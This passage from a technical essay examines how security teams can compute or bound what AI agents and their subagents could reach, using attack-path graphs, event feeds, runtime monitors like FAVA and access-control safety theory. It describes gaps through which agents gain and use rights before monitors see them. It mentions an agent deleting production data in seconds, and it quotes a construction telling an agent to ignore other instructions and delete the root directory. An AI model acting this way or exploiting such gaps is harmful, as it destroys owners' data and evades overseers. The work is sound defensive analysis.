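SpecterOps applies similar reasoning to older Microsoft directories in BloodHound. Members of the Schema Admins group can set the access rules for objects that don't exist yet. A member could grant an account full control over every new object of some type, then wait for an important one to be created. SpecterOps therefore puts the whole group in Tier Zero.

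A type node, such as one for "any subagent", gives the right answer when rules fix the permissions of every new instance, the collector can read those rules, and nobody can give an instance more permissions by a route missing from the graph. Subagents meet these conditions if the host program always limits them to a subset of the parent's permissions. The type node then adds an entry to the release agent's reachable set but no new resources. Subagents that bring their own MCP servers do not meet the conditions.

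Entra's blueprints meet the standard only in part. Agent identities inherit permissions from the blueprint's own identity in the organization, and Semperis notes that these take effect when Entra issues a token. An agent created after the scan will have them from the start, so a type node can include them. But Microsoft also lets organizations customize individual agents. According to Compass Security's *Entra Agent ID from a Security Perspective* (2026), an agent identity can receive group memberships, roles and other grants. The blueprint therefore shows only the minimum permissions a future agent will have.

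Microsoft limits the authority an agent can acquire. Compass Security reports that an agent identity cannot hold the Global Administrator role, so a snapshot needs no edge from future agents to that role. An agent identity can hold other privileged roles, including Windows 365 Administrator, which can manage security groups. An analyst who wanted a safe upper bound on an agent's authority would also have to trace what those groups can reach.

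In the release agent's case, a collector that has recorded the provider's default identity can draw an edge to it from the type node for new machines, and another from that identity to the company's cloud storage. Suppose again that the engineer approves the role, and add the node for subagents. The iteration then runs as follows:

| Round | Added to the reachable set |
|---|---|
| 1 | repository, deploy token, production role, any subagent |
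| 2 | deployed service, any new machine |
| 3 | default identity |
| 4 | cloud storage |
| 5 | nothing |

The reachable set now has nine members, and the path to cloud storage is visible 15 minutes before the agent creates the machine. If the collector has no record of the default identity, the iteration ends after round two and the storage stays out of the set.

### Tools and relationships without an edge

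The function that emails customers is missing even from the larger set. The team could add a node for "any tool in the registry", but would not know which edges to draw from that node. It could draw a few based on the privileges of the program that starts a local tool, but a remote tool's credentials may cover systems that the company's collectors have never scanned. Drawing an edge from the tool node to everything would be safe but useless, because every agent that may install a tool would then appear able to reach everything. The tool node becomes useful if the company allows only tools it has examined.

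The graph may lack edges even for relationships that exist at the time of the scan. According to Shamir, the relationships that SpecterOps omits from the Entra extension include permission to run an automated workflow without editing it and the identities of agents built in Azure AI Foundry, Microsoft's development platform. AWSHound does not collect assignments from IAM Identity Center, through which companies can give staff access to many AWS accounts. When it fails to collect the policy for an encryption key, it assumes that there is no access, but when a condition is unknown, it assumes that there is access.

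A missing edge can therefore mean either that the access does not exist or that the collector could not confirm it. For example, an employee may be allowed to run a workflow that uses a colleague's credentials to update a payroll database. If that workflow is the employee's only route to the database, the graph shows no path, just as it would for an employee with no access.

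## The case for recomputing the graph as it changes

Even a graph with no missing edges starts to go out of date as soon as the collector finishes. By 09:20 the release agent controls a machine that did not exist at 09:00. The argument is that if authority keeps changing, the team has to keep the graph current. It can scan more often, update the graph whenever a system reports a change, or compute a fresh answer before each agent action.

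### Scanning more often

A scan catches a short-lived token only if it runs while the token is live. If scans run every T minutes and a token lasts d minutes, the probability that a scan falls within the token's life is

P = min(1, d / T),

provided the token starts at a random point in the scanning schedule. If the agent uses one 15-minute token a day, moving from daily to hourly scans raises the chance from about 1% to 15/60, or 25%. A lasting change, such as a new machine, always shows up eventually, after an average wait of half the interval.

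| Time between scans | Chance of catching a 15-minute token | Chance of catching a two-hour role | Average wait to see a lasting change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | 1% | 8% | 12 hours |
| 6 hours | 4% | 33% | 3 hours |
| 1 hour | 25% | 100% | 30 minutes |
| 15 minutes | 100% | 100% | 7.5 minutes |

Repeating the scan helps only if the times are random. If they are, daily scans have a 1 − (95/96)³⁰, or about 27%, chance of catching at least one of the agent's tokens within 30 days. A company that always scans at 02:00 and deploys at 09:00 would never catch one.

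Current products scan much less often than every 15 minutes. SpecterOps' *Create a Data Collection Schedule* says daily collection is usually enough because directory objects tend to change slowly, but suggests collecting login sessions more often, for example every seven hours. AWS (2025) introduced a daily analysis of which users and roles inside an organization can access chosen databases and storage. According to Google Cloud's *Attack exposure scores and attack paths*, Google simulates attacks about every six hours, and creating or changing a resource does not trigger a new run. Google's simulated attacker also starts from the public internet, so even constant runs would not show what an agent already inside the company could reach.

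Scans of large networks also take too long to repeat every few minutes. SpecterOps' *SharpHound Collection FAQ* gives examples of BloodHound's Windows collector taking 45 minutes on a network with 4,000 computers and three hours on one with more than 500,000. An edge that the collector reads at the start of a three-hour scan may be gone by the end, so the scan doesn't really record a single instant.

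SpecterOps already has a partial answer for login sessions, which come and go much as tokens do. *SharpHound Community Edition* describes a mode that collects sessions repeatedly for two hours. BloodHound's commercial edition then keeps each session edge for three days by default, according to SpecterOps' *Data Reconciliation and Retention*, because it treats the edge as evidence of a pattern of behavior. An administrator who logged in to a server on Monday will probably do so again. The same reasoning applies to a deploy token that the agent obtains every day. However, the graph then mixes observations from different times and can show a path whose edges never existed together.

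### Updating the graph from events

An event feed lets the team detect temporary access even if no snapshot was taken while it was active. When a system issues a token or activates a role, it records the time and the identity involved, and that record remains after the access expires.

*MI9* (Wang, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) proposes such a feed for agents. The feed's events include authorization requests, tool calls and subagent launches, and a delegation graph tracks which permissions each subagent has inherited. If an agent's goal or level of risk changes, MI9 re-evaluates its permissions and can revoke them during the run. The feed can be incomplete because some agent software reports little beyond the agent's outward actions. The researchers tested MI9 on 1,000 synthetic scenarios written by language models, so the results provide little evidence about the gaps in a real company's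 logs.

A system must write a record of each change, deliver it and run the analysis before it has a new result. CloudTrail, AWS's logging service, delivers records about five minutes after a call on average, but AWS doesn't guarantee that time, according to its *Working with CloudTrail log files*. AWS's IAM Access Analyzer looks for resources that outsiders can access. *Understand how IAM Access Analyzer findings work* says the tool may take up to 30 minutes to update a finding after someone modifies a policy. With a 30-minute delay, the result for a 15-minute token could arrive 15 minutes after the token expired.

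AWS says that if CloudTrail has a delivery problem, a policy change does not trigger a new analysis and waits for the next periodic scan, which comes within 24 hours. An event-driven system therefore still needs regular scans to find changes that its event feed missed.

CloudTrail's records also come in no particular order, according to AWS's *CloudTrail concepts*. If someone activates a role and deactivates it early, a tool that processes the deactivation record first could then add an edge for a role that is no longer active. The tool can avoid this by waiting for late records and sorting them by time, but this adds to the delay. By default, CloudTrail leaves out data events, which cover operations on a resource's contents, such as reading a stored file. The feed could then show that the release agent created a test machine but not that it read the company's storage from there.

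Alerts can arrive much sooner than new attack paths. Google Cloud's *When to expect findings in Security Command Center* lists a delay of minutes for a preview service that detects threats on Google's agent platform. A security team could learn of an agent's suspicious behavior hours before Google next recalculates the attack paths.

### Recomputing only what has changed

Repeating the whole search after every event would take a lot of computing time in a large company. New edges are easy to handle because they never shrink the reachable set. If an edge x → y appears and x is already in the set, the tool can just continue the search from y. When the test machine appears at 09:15, the tool adds the machine, its default identity and the cloud storage to the set.

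Removing an edge is harder because the agent may have another route to the same node. When the production role expires at 10:06, the tool must remove the agent's edge to the role but keep the test machine in the reachable set, since the agent can still log in to it. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* describes VERA, a system that follows a similar rule for delegation. After VERA revokes one edge, access to a shared agent continues as long as an independent path still authorizes it.

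*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) splits the update into two steps. The system first searches a dependency graph for the paths that a change might affect, which limits how much it has to recheck. It then applies its policy to decide whether authority on those paths has actually changed.

Temporary access means permissions must be removed often. *Scalable Privilege Analysis for Multi-Cloud Big Data Platforms* (Sitharaman, Karim and colleagues, 2025) uses a hypergraph, in which one edge can join any number of nodes. A temporary grant to 50 users can be a single edge, and deleting that edge ends access for all of them. In tests with 200 to 4,000 users, the method was ten times as fast as an older attribute-based one. But building the hypergraph is slow, and the paper only sketches the proofs of its speed claims.

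Most academic work on cloud attack graphs does not recompute the graph as it changes. *Demand-Driven Vulnerability Detection for Cloud Security Posture Management* (2026) observes that this work still runs in batches, and that newer automated methods also reason over a given configuration snapshot.

### Scoring an account by its history

Old snapshots can reveal changes that the latest one does not. *Privilege Risk Evolution for Non-Human Identities* (Parisel, 2026) studies cloud accounts that belong to software. Such an account may hold only the Reader role today but may have been an Owner, with full control, last month. An assessment based only on the current snapshot rates it as a Reader, even if it regularly becomes an Owner again.

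Parisel builds a graph whose nodes are permission states. A state is the full set of roles that an account holds, together with the level of the organization at which each role applies. If an account moves from state f to state g between two consecutive snapshots, the graph gains an edge f → g. Parisel then finds the graph's strongly connected components. These are the largest groups in which observed changes lead, directly or through other states, from every state to every other. The risk score of a component C is that of its most privileged state:

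risk(C) = max {privilege(g) | g ∈ C}.

Suppose accounts have moved from Reader to Owner, from Owner to Contributor, and from Contributor back to Reader. The three states form one component, so an account that is a Reader today gets the Owner's score. Parisel calls this component a ratchet because at least one change has no direct reverse, such as the move from Reader to Owner.

The score doesn't account for permanent escalations. If accounts have moved from Reader to Owner and none has moved back, the two states belong to different components, so an account that is still a Reader keeps the Reader's score. Following the observed changes forward, as an attack-path search does, would give that account the Owner's score.

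The data are about 100 snapshots of one organization's Azure environment, taken over roughly a year and covering 31,000 accounts. Most groups of related accounts had only one permission state. In the most active group, 132 of about 1,200 accounts repeatedly showed ratchets. Parisel repeated the analysis over 21 windows of different lengths, and the strongest ratchets appeared in 18 of them. Parisel calls these windows independent, but they all end at the same snapshot, so each contains all the shorter ones. The 18 windows are therefore much weaker evidence than 18 separate periods would be.

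Parisel also backtested whether one short window could identify the accounts whose ratchets recur across many window lengths. With 15 snapshots, the method flagged 99 accounts, of which 93 were correct. All 94 accounts flagged with 18 snapshots were correct, as were all 95 flagged with 21. The paper's headline claim of zero false positives therefore holds only for the two longer windows. The method also missed 29% of the recurring ratchets with 15 snapshots and 19% with 21.

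This is a weak test of prediction. The longer windows add older snapshots to the same recent ones, so a match does not show that a ratchet found today will continue next month. Parisel acknowledges that the test has no separate later period and treats the results as upper bounds. Whether ratchets lead to security incidents is also untested.

For agents, the larger limit is that the graph contains only changes that have already happened between snapshots. The model does not cover just-in-time access, and with snapshots three or four days apart, it would miss any role that an account gains and loses in between. A new agent has no history, but it can take the score of other accounts in the same permission state. This would often have worked in this environment, where Parisel found that 99.2% of the about 12,000 accounts that appeared after the first snapshot came to share a state with an account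 from that snapshot, nearly always when first seen.

### Checking a growing graph before each action

*FAVA* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) recomputes much more often. It updates its graph with each event and checks it before every action that could have consequences, such as sending a message or deleting a file. The graph covers a single agent's task. Its nodes include data sources, tool calls and destinations, and its edges show where data flows and which steps must come first.

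A language model first turns the written task into a structured list of the data involved, the actions, and any conditions on them. An ordinary program converts the list into the graph. Suppose the agent then reads a file of passwords, summarizes it and tries to post the summary in a chat channel:

1. Reading the file adds a node with the label "secret".
2. The label spreads along the data-flow edges to the summary, unless a trusted redaction program has processed the text.
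3. The proposed post adds a node that needs permission to send.
4. A solver, which determines whether a set of logical conditions can all be true together, looks for a way to grant that permission without breaking the policy.

Let H[v, secret] mean that node v carries the label, and A[v, send] that v has permission to send. The policy requires, for every node v,

¬(H[v, secret] ∧ A[v, send]).

The post needs the permission and carries the label, so the solver finds no solution. FAVA blocks the post and reports the path from the password file. FAVA might have allowed a post to the same channel before the agent read the file, so the graph has to be current.

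FAVA made the correct decision in 90.5% of 801 test cases. It blocked 631 of the 638 cases it should have blocked, but also 69 of the 163 it should have allowed. A system that blocked everything would have been correct in 79.7% of the cases. FAVA's results differ greatly between the four test sets.

| Test set | Violations blocked | Legitimate cases blocked | Correct decisions | Correct if everything were blocked |
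|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAgentSafety | 301 of 303 | 54 of 56 | 84.4% | 84.4% |
| OctoBench | 196 of 201 | 15 of 16 | 90.8% | 92.6% |
| ActPlane, public cases | 20 of 20 | 0 of 15 | 100% | 57.1% |
| ActPlane, traces | 114 of 114 | 0 of 76 | 100% | 60.0% |
| All | 631 of 638 | 69 of 163 | 90.5% | 79.7% |

On OpenAgentSafety and OctoBench, FAVA did no better than blocking everything, and it allowed only three of the 72 legitimate cases. Its whole advantage comes from the ActPlane sets. On the larger set, FAVA was given evidence that the benchmark's designers had already labeled, so it did not have to discover the violations.

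Some of the false blocks are deliberate. Even when the solver finds no violation, FAVA refuses the action if the language model has marked the task as sensitive, dangerous or ambiguous. In other cases the model misread the task, as when FAVA blocked an apology because it quoted an insult the user had supplied.

The tests support updating the graph during the run. When the researchers switched off the updates and blocking, the score on the ActPlane traces fell from 100% to 40%, which is what a system that allowed everything would get. The check takes a median of less than a millisecond, after an initial reading of the task that takes about 19 seconds. But the largest graph in the speed test had ten nodes, so the speed result does not extend to a graph of a whole company.

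An attack-path tool gives an analyst a result to act on later, while FAVA uses its graph to decide whether a proposed action can proceed. Because the action waits for that decision, FAVA avoids the delay of an event feed, but its guarantee depends on every relevant action passing through its gateway. The solver checks one proposed action against what has happened so far and, unlike an attack-path tool, doesn't compute what the agent could reach later. FAVA is therefore a runtime monitor, though it checks actions against a changing graph where other monitors apply a fixed limit.

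The facts can still change between the check and the action, which FAVA's prototype doesn't address. *Authorization Closure Graph* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) addresses this by giving every fact and approval a version number. Suppose a user approves a flight for up to $100 and the fare rises from $80 to $120. The new fare invalidates the payment that depended on the old one but doesn't affect another passenger's booking. Just before the agent acts, the system checks that every version the action depends on is still current.

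The researchers tested this by changing a permission or a fact before the action. Reusing the old approval led to unsafe actions in 702 cases, while their system produced none. They built these cases to provoke the failure, so the number does not indicate how common it is. In simulated airline and retail tasks with three models, where such changes arose less artificially, task runs with an unsafe action fell from 75 without the system to eight with it.

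### Gaining and using a right between updates

However quickly the team updates the graph, it describes only the present. At 09:14, a perfectly current graph of the release agent's authority contains no test machine. A minute later the machine exists and the agent can read the company's storage. If the agent gains a right at time a and uses it at time u, and the new result takes time L to arrive, the result comes before the use only if

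a + L < u.

PocketOS's agent deleted the production data in nine seconds, so a log that arrived five minutes later would have come too late to prevent the loss. Making the agent wait for a check solves this problem for actions that pass through the gateway, but not if the agent starts a program on the test machine that reads the storage directly. Graph edges that represent rights the agent could acquire help here because they can show a latent path before the agent takes the first step.

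Much of an agent's authority lasts longer than the delay in updating the graph. If the company scans daily at 09:00, it first sees the test machine almost 24 hours after the agent created it. Hourly scans would show it at 10:00, and an event feed with a five-minute delay would show it at 09:20. The team could then delete the machine before the agent had copied much of the storage. Faster updates shorten the exposure, but they don't limit what the agent can do in the meantime.

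Updating the graph also helps after the damage has started. The event record identifies the agent that created the machine, and a forward search from the machine lists the data and credentials to check. The team can use that list to decide what to revoke, though some services may keep accepting revoked tokens until they expire. For novel authority, such as the release-notes tool's ability to email customers, an update may be the first sign that the access exists, if the feed covers tool lists as well as cloud resources.

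## The case for bounding every possible future

Even a graph that updates instantly shows the test machine only after the agent has created it. The security team could instead use the rules for how permissions change to compute, at 09:00, a set that contains everything the release agent could ever obtain. If the payroll database is outside that set, the team can rule out access to it for as long as the rules stay the same. TAC's search does something like this for a catalog of AWS operations. Since the 1970s, theorists have been asking which systems allow such a computation.

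### The safety question

*Protection in Operating Systems* (Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman, 1976) gave the problem its standard form. Its model describes a system's state with a set of subjects, a set of objects and a table called the access matrix. Subjects are active things, such as running programs. Objects are whatever a subject can have rights over, including other subjects. The matrix P has a row for each subject and a column for each object, and the cell P[s, o] lists the rights that subject s has over object o.

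Rights change only through commands. Each command lists the rights that must already be present, then enters or deletes rights, or creates or destroys subjects and objects. For example, the release agent a could activate its production role through the command

if eligible ∈ P[a, role], then enter active into P[a, role].

A command leaks a right r if it enters r into a cell that did not contain it. The starting state Q₀ is unsafe for r if there is a state Q such that

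Q₀ ⊢* Q and some command leaks r from Q,

where ⊢* stands for any number of commands, including none. Otherwise Q₀ is safe for r. An added command can narrow the question to one object, such as the payroll database.

Answering this question requires no forecast, because the model lets commands run in any order, whenever their conditions hold. A right counts as leaked even if the same command immediately deletes it, since its holder could have used it in between. A 15-minute deploy token therefore counts the same as a permanent one.

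Harrison and colleagues recommend first removing "reliable" subjects from the matrix, meaning those who could pass on the right but whom the owner trusts not to. Otherwise nearly every system would be unsafe, because the owner could always give access away. For the release agent, removing the engineer means assuming that she never approves the production role.

### A matrix that works as a computer

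No algorithm can answer the safety question for every system. Harrison and colleagues proved this by building an access matrix that imitates a Turing machine, a simple mathematical model of a computer. A Turing machine has a tape divided into cells, each with one symbol, and a head that sits on one cell. The machine is in one of a fixed number of states. At each step, a table of rules determines which symbol the head writes, which way it moves and which state comes next. No algorithm can determine, for every Turing machine, whether it will ever reach a chosen final state.

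Each tape cell becomes a subject in the matrix, and each subject owns the next one, which preserves the order of the cells. A subject's rights over itself record the symbol in its cell. The subject under the head has an extra right that represents the machine's state, and the last subject has a right called "end".

Suppose the machine is in state q, with its head on the second cell of a tape that reads W, X, Y, Z. Its rules require it to replace X with Y, move left and enter state p. The matching command checks that s₁ owns s₂ and that s₂ has the rights X and q over itself. It deletes those two rights, then gives s₂ the right Y over itself and s₁ the right p over itself.

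| Subject | Rights over itself before | Rights over itself after |
|---|---|---|
| s₁ | W | W, p |
| s₂ | X, q | Y |
| s₃ | Y | Y |
| s₄ | Z, end | Z, end |

If the head moves past the last subject, another command creates a new subject, so the matrix can grow with the tape. At most one command can run in any state, so the matrix follows the machine step by step. The right that stands for the final state appears only if the machine reaches that state. An algorithm for the safety question would therefore also determine whether an arbitrary Turing machine reaches its final state, which no algorithm can do.

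This proof requires an unlimited supply of new subjects. Real systems have finite memory, so the question is decidable in principle. But Harrison and colleagues showed that it is PSPACE-complete even without creation, and every known algorithm for such problems can take exponential time.

The theorem leaves open whether a particular company can get an answer. Miller and Shapiro complain that readers often take it to rule one out, when it shows only how easy it is to design rules that make the question undecidable. In *On Safety in Discretionary Access Control*, Li and Tripunitara call it a myth that safety is undecidable wherever owners control access to their own objects. They give an algorithm that decides safety for one well-known scheme of that kind, in time that grows with the cube of the input's size.

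### Rules that make the question decidable

Harrison and colleagues also found one decidable case, in which each command performs a single operation. Tripunitara and Li, in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, later found an error in the proof of how hard this case is. The case would be little use for agents anyway, because starting a subagent takes at least two operations, one to create it and one to record who controls it. Sandhu (1992), in *The Typed Access Matrix Model*, points out that single-operation systems cannot distinguish one parent's children from another's.

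A take-grant system is a graph whose edges carry rights, and only four rules can change it. A subject with the "take" right over a node can copy that node's rights, and a subject with the "grant" right can give the node its own rights. Subjects can also create nodes and give up rights. *The Transfer of Information and Authority in a Protection System* (Bishop and Snyder, 1979) gives the exact conditions under which one node can obtain a right from another. Testing these conditions takes time proportional to the size of the graph, even though subjects can create any number of new nodes.

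The results can be surprising. Suppose a coordinating agent can grant rights to a worker but cannot take any from it, and the worker can write to a database. The coordinator can still get write access if the worker cooperates:

1. The coordinator creates a shared object, over which it has both take and grant rights.
2. It gives the worker the grant right over the object.
3. The worker grants the object its right to write to the database.
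4. The coordinator takes that right from the object.

The right has moved against the direction of the only edge between the two agents. A reviewer who assumed that delegation runs only from parent to child would miss this. Sandhu warns that small changes to the take-grant rules greatly change how rights spread, so a company cannot assume the fast test still works for similar rules.

Bishop and Snyder also cover information that moves without any change in permissions. In one of their examples, Charlie copies a private file into a mailbox that Baker can read. A third user, Abel, can take Baker's right to read the mailbox and so learn the file's contents, though Charlie may have meant only Baker to see them. Information can spread the same way among subagents that share a workspace. Testing for such transfers, alone or combined with changes in permissions, also takes linear time.

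Both tests assume that everyone cooperates fully, which Bishop and Snyder call prudent but perhaps unrealistic. They suggest counting how many subjects would have to cooperate and treating a transfer that needs many subjects as less likely. That may suit human employees better than agents, because ten subagents that run the same model and read the same planted instruction would hardly be deciding independently whether to cooperate.

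Sandhu's model gives every subject and object a permanent type. A creation graph has an edge from one type to another if something of the first type can help create something of the second. If this graph has no cycles and rights only accumulate, the safety question is decidable. For agents, the condition on cycles limits which types may start which others. A release agent might start testers, and testers might start checkers, as long as no checker can start a tester or a release agent.

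Tokens that expire can still fit the requirement that rights only accumulate, because an analyst can ignore any deletion that someone can reverse by granting the right again. The release agent, for example, can always request another deploy token. A single-use approval is different, because nobody may ever renew it. Ignoring its expiry can make the computed set too large but never too small, because no command in this model requires a right to be absent.

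Sandhu's algorithm first creates every subject and object that could affect the result. It orders the creating commands so that parents come before children, and applies each one once to every possible combination of parents. It then applies all the other commands until the matrix stops changing. The final matrix contains every right that an original subject could ever hold over an original object.

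Creating each kind of descendant once is enough because the rules treat descendants with the same ancestry alike. If one tester could obtain a right, so could any other tester with the same parent. The problem is still NP-hard in general, so no known method is fast in every case. But if no command involves more than three subjects and objects, the running time is polynomial in the size of the initial matrix. Sandhu argues that such systems are adequate for practical policies in which rights accumulate, but the worked example concerns military documents, and agent systems may have messier rules.

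Companies also depend on lists that other organizations control. For example, a company may let any agent that a supplier has certified open support tickets. Whether an unknown agent could ever open one depends on whether the supplier can add agents to its list. If the company has a guarantee that the list will not grow, it may be able to rule this out. *Beyond Proof-of-compliance* (Li, Mitchell and Winsborough, 2005) studies systems in which one party delegates access decisions to others in this way. It shows that the main security questions about these systems are decidable, unlike in the general case studied in 1976.

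Tan, Davies and colleagues (2025) analyze a more recent standard, Next Generation Access Control, in *Safety Analysis in the NGAC Model*. In this standard, users and resources have attributes, and a user can access a resource if a path through those attributes connects them. The analysis requires a finite list of everything that could ever exist, so a company would have to name every possible agent, role and tool in advance. It also requires that each command perform only one operation. Even with these restrictions, the problem is coNP-complete, so an exact answer may take exponential time.

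The first part of their algorithm, however, is fast and useful on its own. It applies every command that creates something, without checking the command's conditions, to build a supergraph that contains every state the system can reach. If the supergraph has no path from an agent to a database, no sequence of commands can create one.

If there is a path, the algorithm then checks whether all the path's edges could exist together, which is the slow part. The main obstacle is attributes that exclude one another, such as "teacher", "student" and "staff". With 20 separate groups of three such attributes, the algorithm may have to examine 3²⁰ combinations, or about 3.5 billion. Tan and colleagues leave tests on real data for future work.

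The slow check can also mislead for agents, because an agent doesn't always need the whole path at one moment. It can use one edge, keep what it gains and use the next edge later. For example, the release agent's test machine outlasted the role that created it. If an agent can hold two mutually exclusive roles in turn, the supergraph still contains the path through both.

### Thirteen agents in three rows

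Suppose the release agent may start three testers, and each tester may start three checkers, which cannot start anything. That allows up to 1 + 3 + 9 = 13 agents, but Sandhu's method needs only three representatives: the release agent, one tester and one checker. If each agent could start ten others, down to a depth of five, there could be 111,111 agents, but the method would need only six representatives, provided that each level had a single type.

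An agent might come to control five things: the repository, a deploy token, the production role, a new machine and the cloud storage. In this example, the engineer approves the role, the collector has recorded the provider's default identity, and any parent may share whatever it has with its children. Each round applies every rule to the previous round's result.

| Round | Release agent gains | Tester gains | Checker gains |
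|---|---|---|---|
| Start | repository | nothing | nothing |
| 1 | deploy token, production role | repository | nothing |
| 2 | new machine | deploy token, production role | repository |
| 3 | cloud storage | new machine | deploy token, production role |
| 4 | nothing | cloud storage | new machine |
| 5 | nothing | nothing | cloud storage |
| 6 | nothing | nothing | nothing |

The computation fills 15 cells, compared with 65 in a matrix for all 13 agents. It also shows that every checker could gain access to the storage. If the company changes one rule, so that parents may share only read access to the repository, the testers and checkers never gain any other access. The team then knows that none of them will ever have permission to read the storage, no matter how many the release agent starts.

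Using one row for all the testers also correctly handles a weak form of approval. Suppose one tester may request a deployment if another tester approves it. The single row represents both testers, so the computation treats the approval as available. That is the right worst-case answer, because the release agent could start two testers and instruct them to agree.

If checkers could start new release agents, the lines of descent would never end and Sandhu's algorithm would never finish. Sandhu allows one exception, in which a subject creates others of its own type that are no more powerful than itself, such as an agent that starts copies of itself with equal or lesser permissions. The 1992 paper does not detail how the algorithm handles this case.

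A team that can accept an approximate answer can use a simpler method, which merges all agents of a type into one row from the start, regardless of ancestry, and ignores every deletion. The merged row will include anything that any agent of that type could ever do, because merging only adds rights and the commands never require a right to be absent. The number of rows is fixed, so the computation always ends, even for systems where the exact question is undecidable. But if one release agent can read the payroll database, the merged row makes it look as though all of them can.

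### A reliable "no" and an uncertain "maybe"

A conservative bound on Bob's future permissions is useful mainly when it rules something out. Miller and Shapiro explain that such a bound gives "a reliable 'no' or 'maybe'". Bob will never get a permission that the computed set excludes. He may or may not get one that it includes, because the bound may be loose.

Bounds differ in the facts they use. An arrangement-only bound uses the current permissions and the rules for changing them, and assumes every program will do the worst it can. A partially behavioral bound also uses knowledge of how some programs work. Either kind can apply to permission or to authority, and the difference matters for the testers.

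Suppose again that parents may share only read access to the repository.

| Question about a tester | Facts used | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Can it ever have permission to read the cloud storage? | permissions and the rules for changing them | no |
| Can it ever learn what is in the cloud storage? | permissions and the rules for changing them | maybe |
| Can it ever learn what is in the cloud storage? | the same, plus the code that writes its instructions | no |

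The second answer is "maybe" because the release agent could read the storage and copy the contents into a tester's instructions. If an ordinary program gives every tester the same fixed text, and the testers have no other contact with the release agent, the answer is "no" until somebody changes the program.

Miller and Shapiro criticize three decades of research for relying only on arrangements of permissions, which led researchers to declare some workable policies impossible. For example, an analyst who ignores the code of the forwarder that Alice can switch off has to assume that Bob can use Carol forever. Reading the code shows that his access ends when Alice switches the forwarder off. Drossopoulou and colleagues have since formally defined such bounds, distinguishing current bounds from eventual ones and bounds based on behavior from those based on the arrangement.

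For agents, the bound should rely on the behavior of the small, ordinary programs around the model, such as forwarders and token services, because an analyst can read their code and work out what they will do with any input. The model's behavior is too changeable to rely on, so the bound should assume the model could do anything it is permitted to do.

Some agents receive more authority as they prove themselves, which complicates the calculation. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?*, bound what such an agent could earn beneath a fixed maximum. They call a bundle of authority a lease. Their bound starts from U, the smallest set of leases that meets these conditions:

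- U contains the agent's initial lease and nothing above the maximum.
- If U contains a lease, it contains every lesser one.
- If an agent acting under leases in U could produce evidence that qualifies it for a further lease, U contains that lease too, cut down to the maximum if necessary.

The bound is everything that any lease in U permits:

Reach = ⋃ {Scope(L) | L ∈ U}.

Suppose the release agent starts with access to the repository. A record of passing tests would qualify it to deploy, and an engineer's signature would qualify it for the production role. If the agent can run the tests, it can produce the record, so the bound includes the right to deploy. It cannot produce the signature, so the bound excludes the production role unless the engineer signs. If the company instead accepted a record of safe deployments for the role, the agent could use its right to deploy to produce that record,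 and the bound would grow to the maximum. Zhang and Zhang conclude that a gate tightens the bound only if passing it requires something the agent cannot bring about, such as a human signature or an outside evaluation.

The bound is deliberately loose. It doesn't track which histories are compatible, so it may combine two leases that no single run could obtain together. It also has no general algorithm, because working out what evidence an agent could produce may require predicting what arbitrary programs will do. An analyst can avoid this problem by assuming that the agent can produce any evidence that doesn't depend on an outsider, which makes the set larger but easy to compute.

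### A registry without limits

All these methods assume a fixed list of commands, and an open tool registry breaks that assumption. Like the graph's node for "any tool in the registry", a safe bound has to allow for the worst tool that anyone could publish. In the matrix, that tool becomes a command that lets any agent allowed to install tools enter any right into any cell of its own row, so the computation fills the whole row in one round.

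Suppose the company has 2,000 databases, machines and accounts, and 30 of its 50 agents may install tools. Those 30 all have the same bound, which contains all 2,000 resources. Any of the other 20 that shares a workspace with one of them could learn almost as much. The answer to nearly every question is then "maybe", and the team can no longer tell which agent to restrict first.

Miller and Shapiro's work on capabilities suggests a partial remedy. In the systems they describe, "only connectivity begets connectivity", so new access always comes from access someone already had. Likewise, a remote tool can read the company's storage only if the company has already given the tool's operator access, or if the agent passes the tool a credential or the data. If the company's systems work this way and the collector has read every resource's policy, the team can replace "anything" with those two sources.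 For a local tool, the team must also add everything the account running the tool can do.

This gives a much smaller set for the company's own resources but doesn't limit effects elsewhere. The release-notes tool could email customers from its operator's own mail server if it had their addresses, and no company policy would prevent this. To bound such effects, the company again needs a registry of reviewed tools, and those tools must not change without another review.

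### The argument from unpredictable agents

Shi, Du and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a survey of agent security, reject the idea of fixing permissions in advance. They argue that it is impossible to quantify an agent's risk before it runs, because nobody can decide in advance what the agent will do. Their argument has four steps:

1. An agent with external memory and repeated tool use can carry out any computation that a Turing machine can.
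2. Predicting whether such an agent will take a particular sensitive action, for any input, is therefore as hard as predicting whether a Turing machine will halt.
3. No algorithm can predict that for every machine.
4. It is therefore impossible to quantify the agent's risk in advance, and static access control fails.

They support the second step by reducing the halting problem to the problem of checking agents for safety. For any Turing machine and input, one can instruct an agent to ignore all other instructions, simulate the machine on that input, and delete the system's root directory if and only if the machine halts. A checker that correctly sorted every agent as safe or unsafe would therefore reveal whether any machine halts. No algorithm can do that, so no such checker exists.

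The first three steps are good reasons to give up on a perfect checker. One could object to the first step because real agents have finite memory and a language model may make a mistake in a long simulation. Neither objection helps much in practice, because a finite system can still be far too complicated to predict, and an agent that makes mistakes is no easier to predict than one that follows instructions perfectly.

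The fourth step does not follow. The theorem is about a checker that must answer "safe" or "unsafe" correctly for every agent. A checker that may also answer "maybe" can be right every time it answers "safe". In the construction, it would check whether the agent has, or could ever obtain, permission to delete the root directory. If not, the directory survives whether or not the machine halts. If so, the checker assumes that the agent will delete it. The checker does not have to predict anything about the machine in either case.

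Shi and colleagues define safety as the agent never generating actions that violate its permissions. This definition concerns what the agent attempts, but the damage depends on which attempts succeed. A working access-control system can refuse a forbidden deletion each time the agent tries it, without anyone needing to predict whether it will try.

A bound can also show the most money a company could lose. Suppose the worst an agent could do is destroy a test server that costs $2,000 to rebuild and publish a faulty release that costs $50,000 to withdraw. If each can happen only once, the company knows before the run that it can lose at most $52,000. It doesn't know how likely the loss is, but knowing the maximum is often enough to decide whether to let the agent run.

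The survey applies the same argument to systems that judge each action in context. A harmless command that lists files may prepare for one that deletes them, and such a system could foresee the whole sequence only by predicting what the agent will do. A bound covers both commands from the start because it includes the results of every permitted sequence.

Zhang and Zhang accept the same impossibility and draw a more useful conclusion from it. Let A be the set of all effects an agent could cause through any sequence of permitted actions. They agree that nobody can compute A exactly in general, because the permitted actions may include running arbitrary programs. An analyst can instead look for a larger set A⁺ that is possible to compute. If B is the set of effects the company is willing to accept, then

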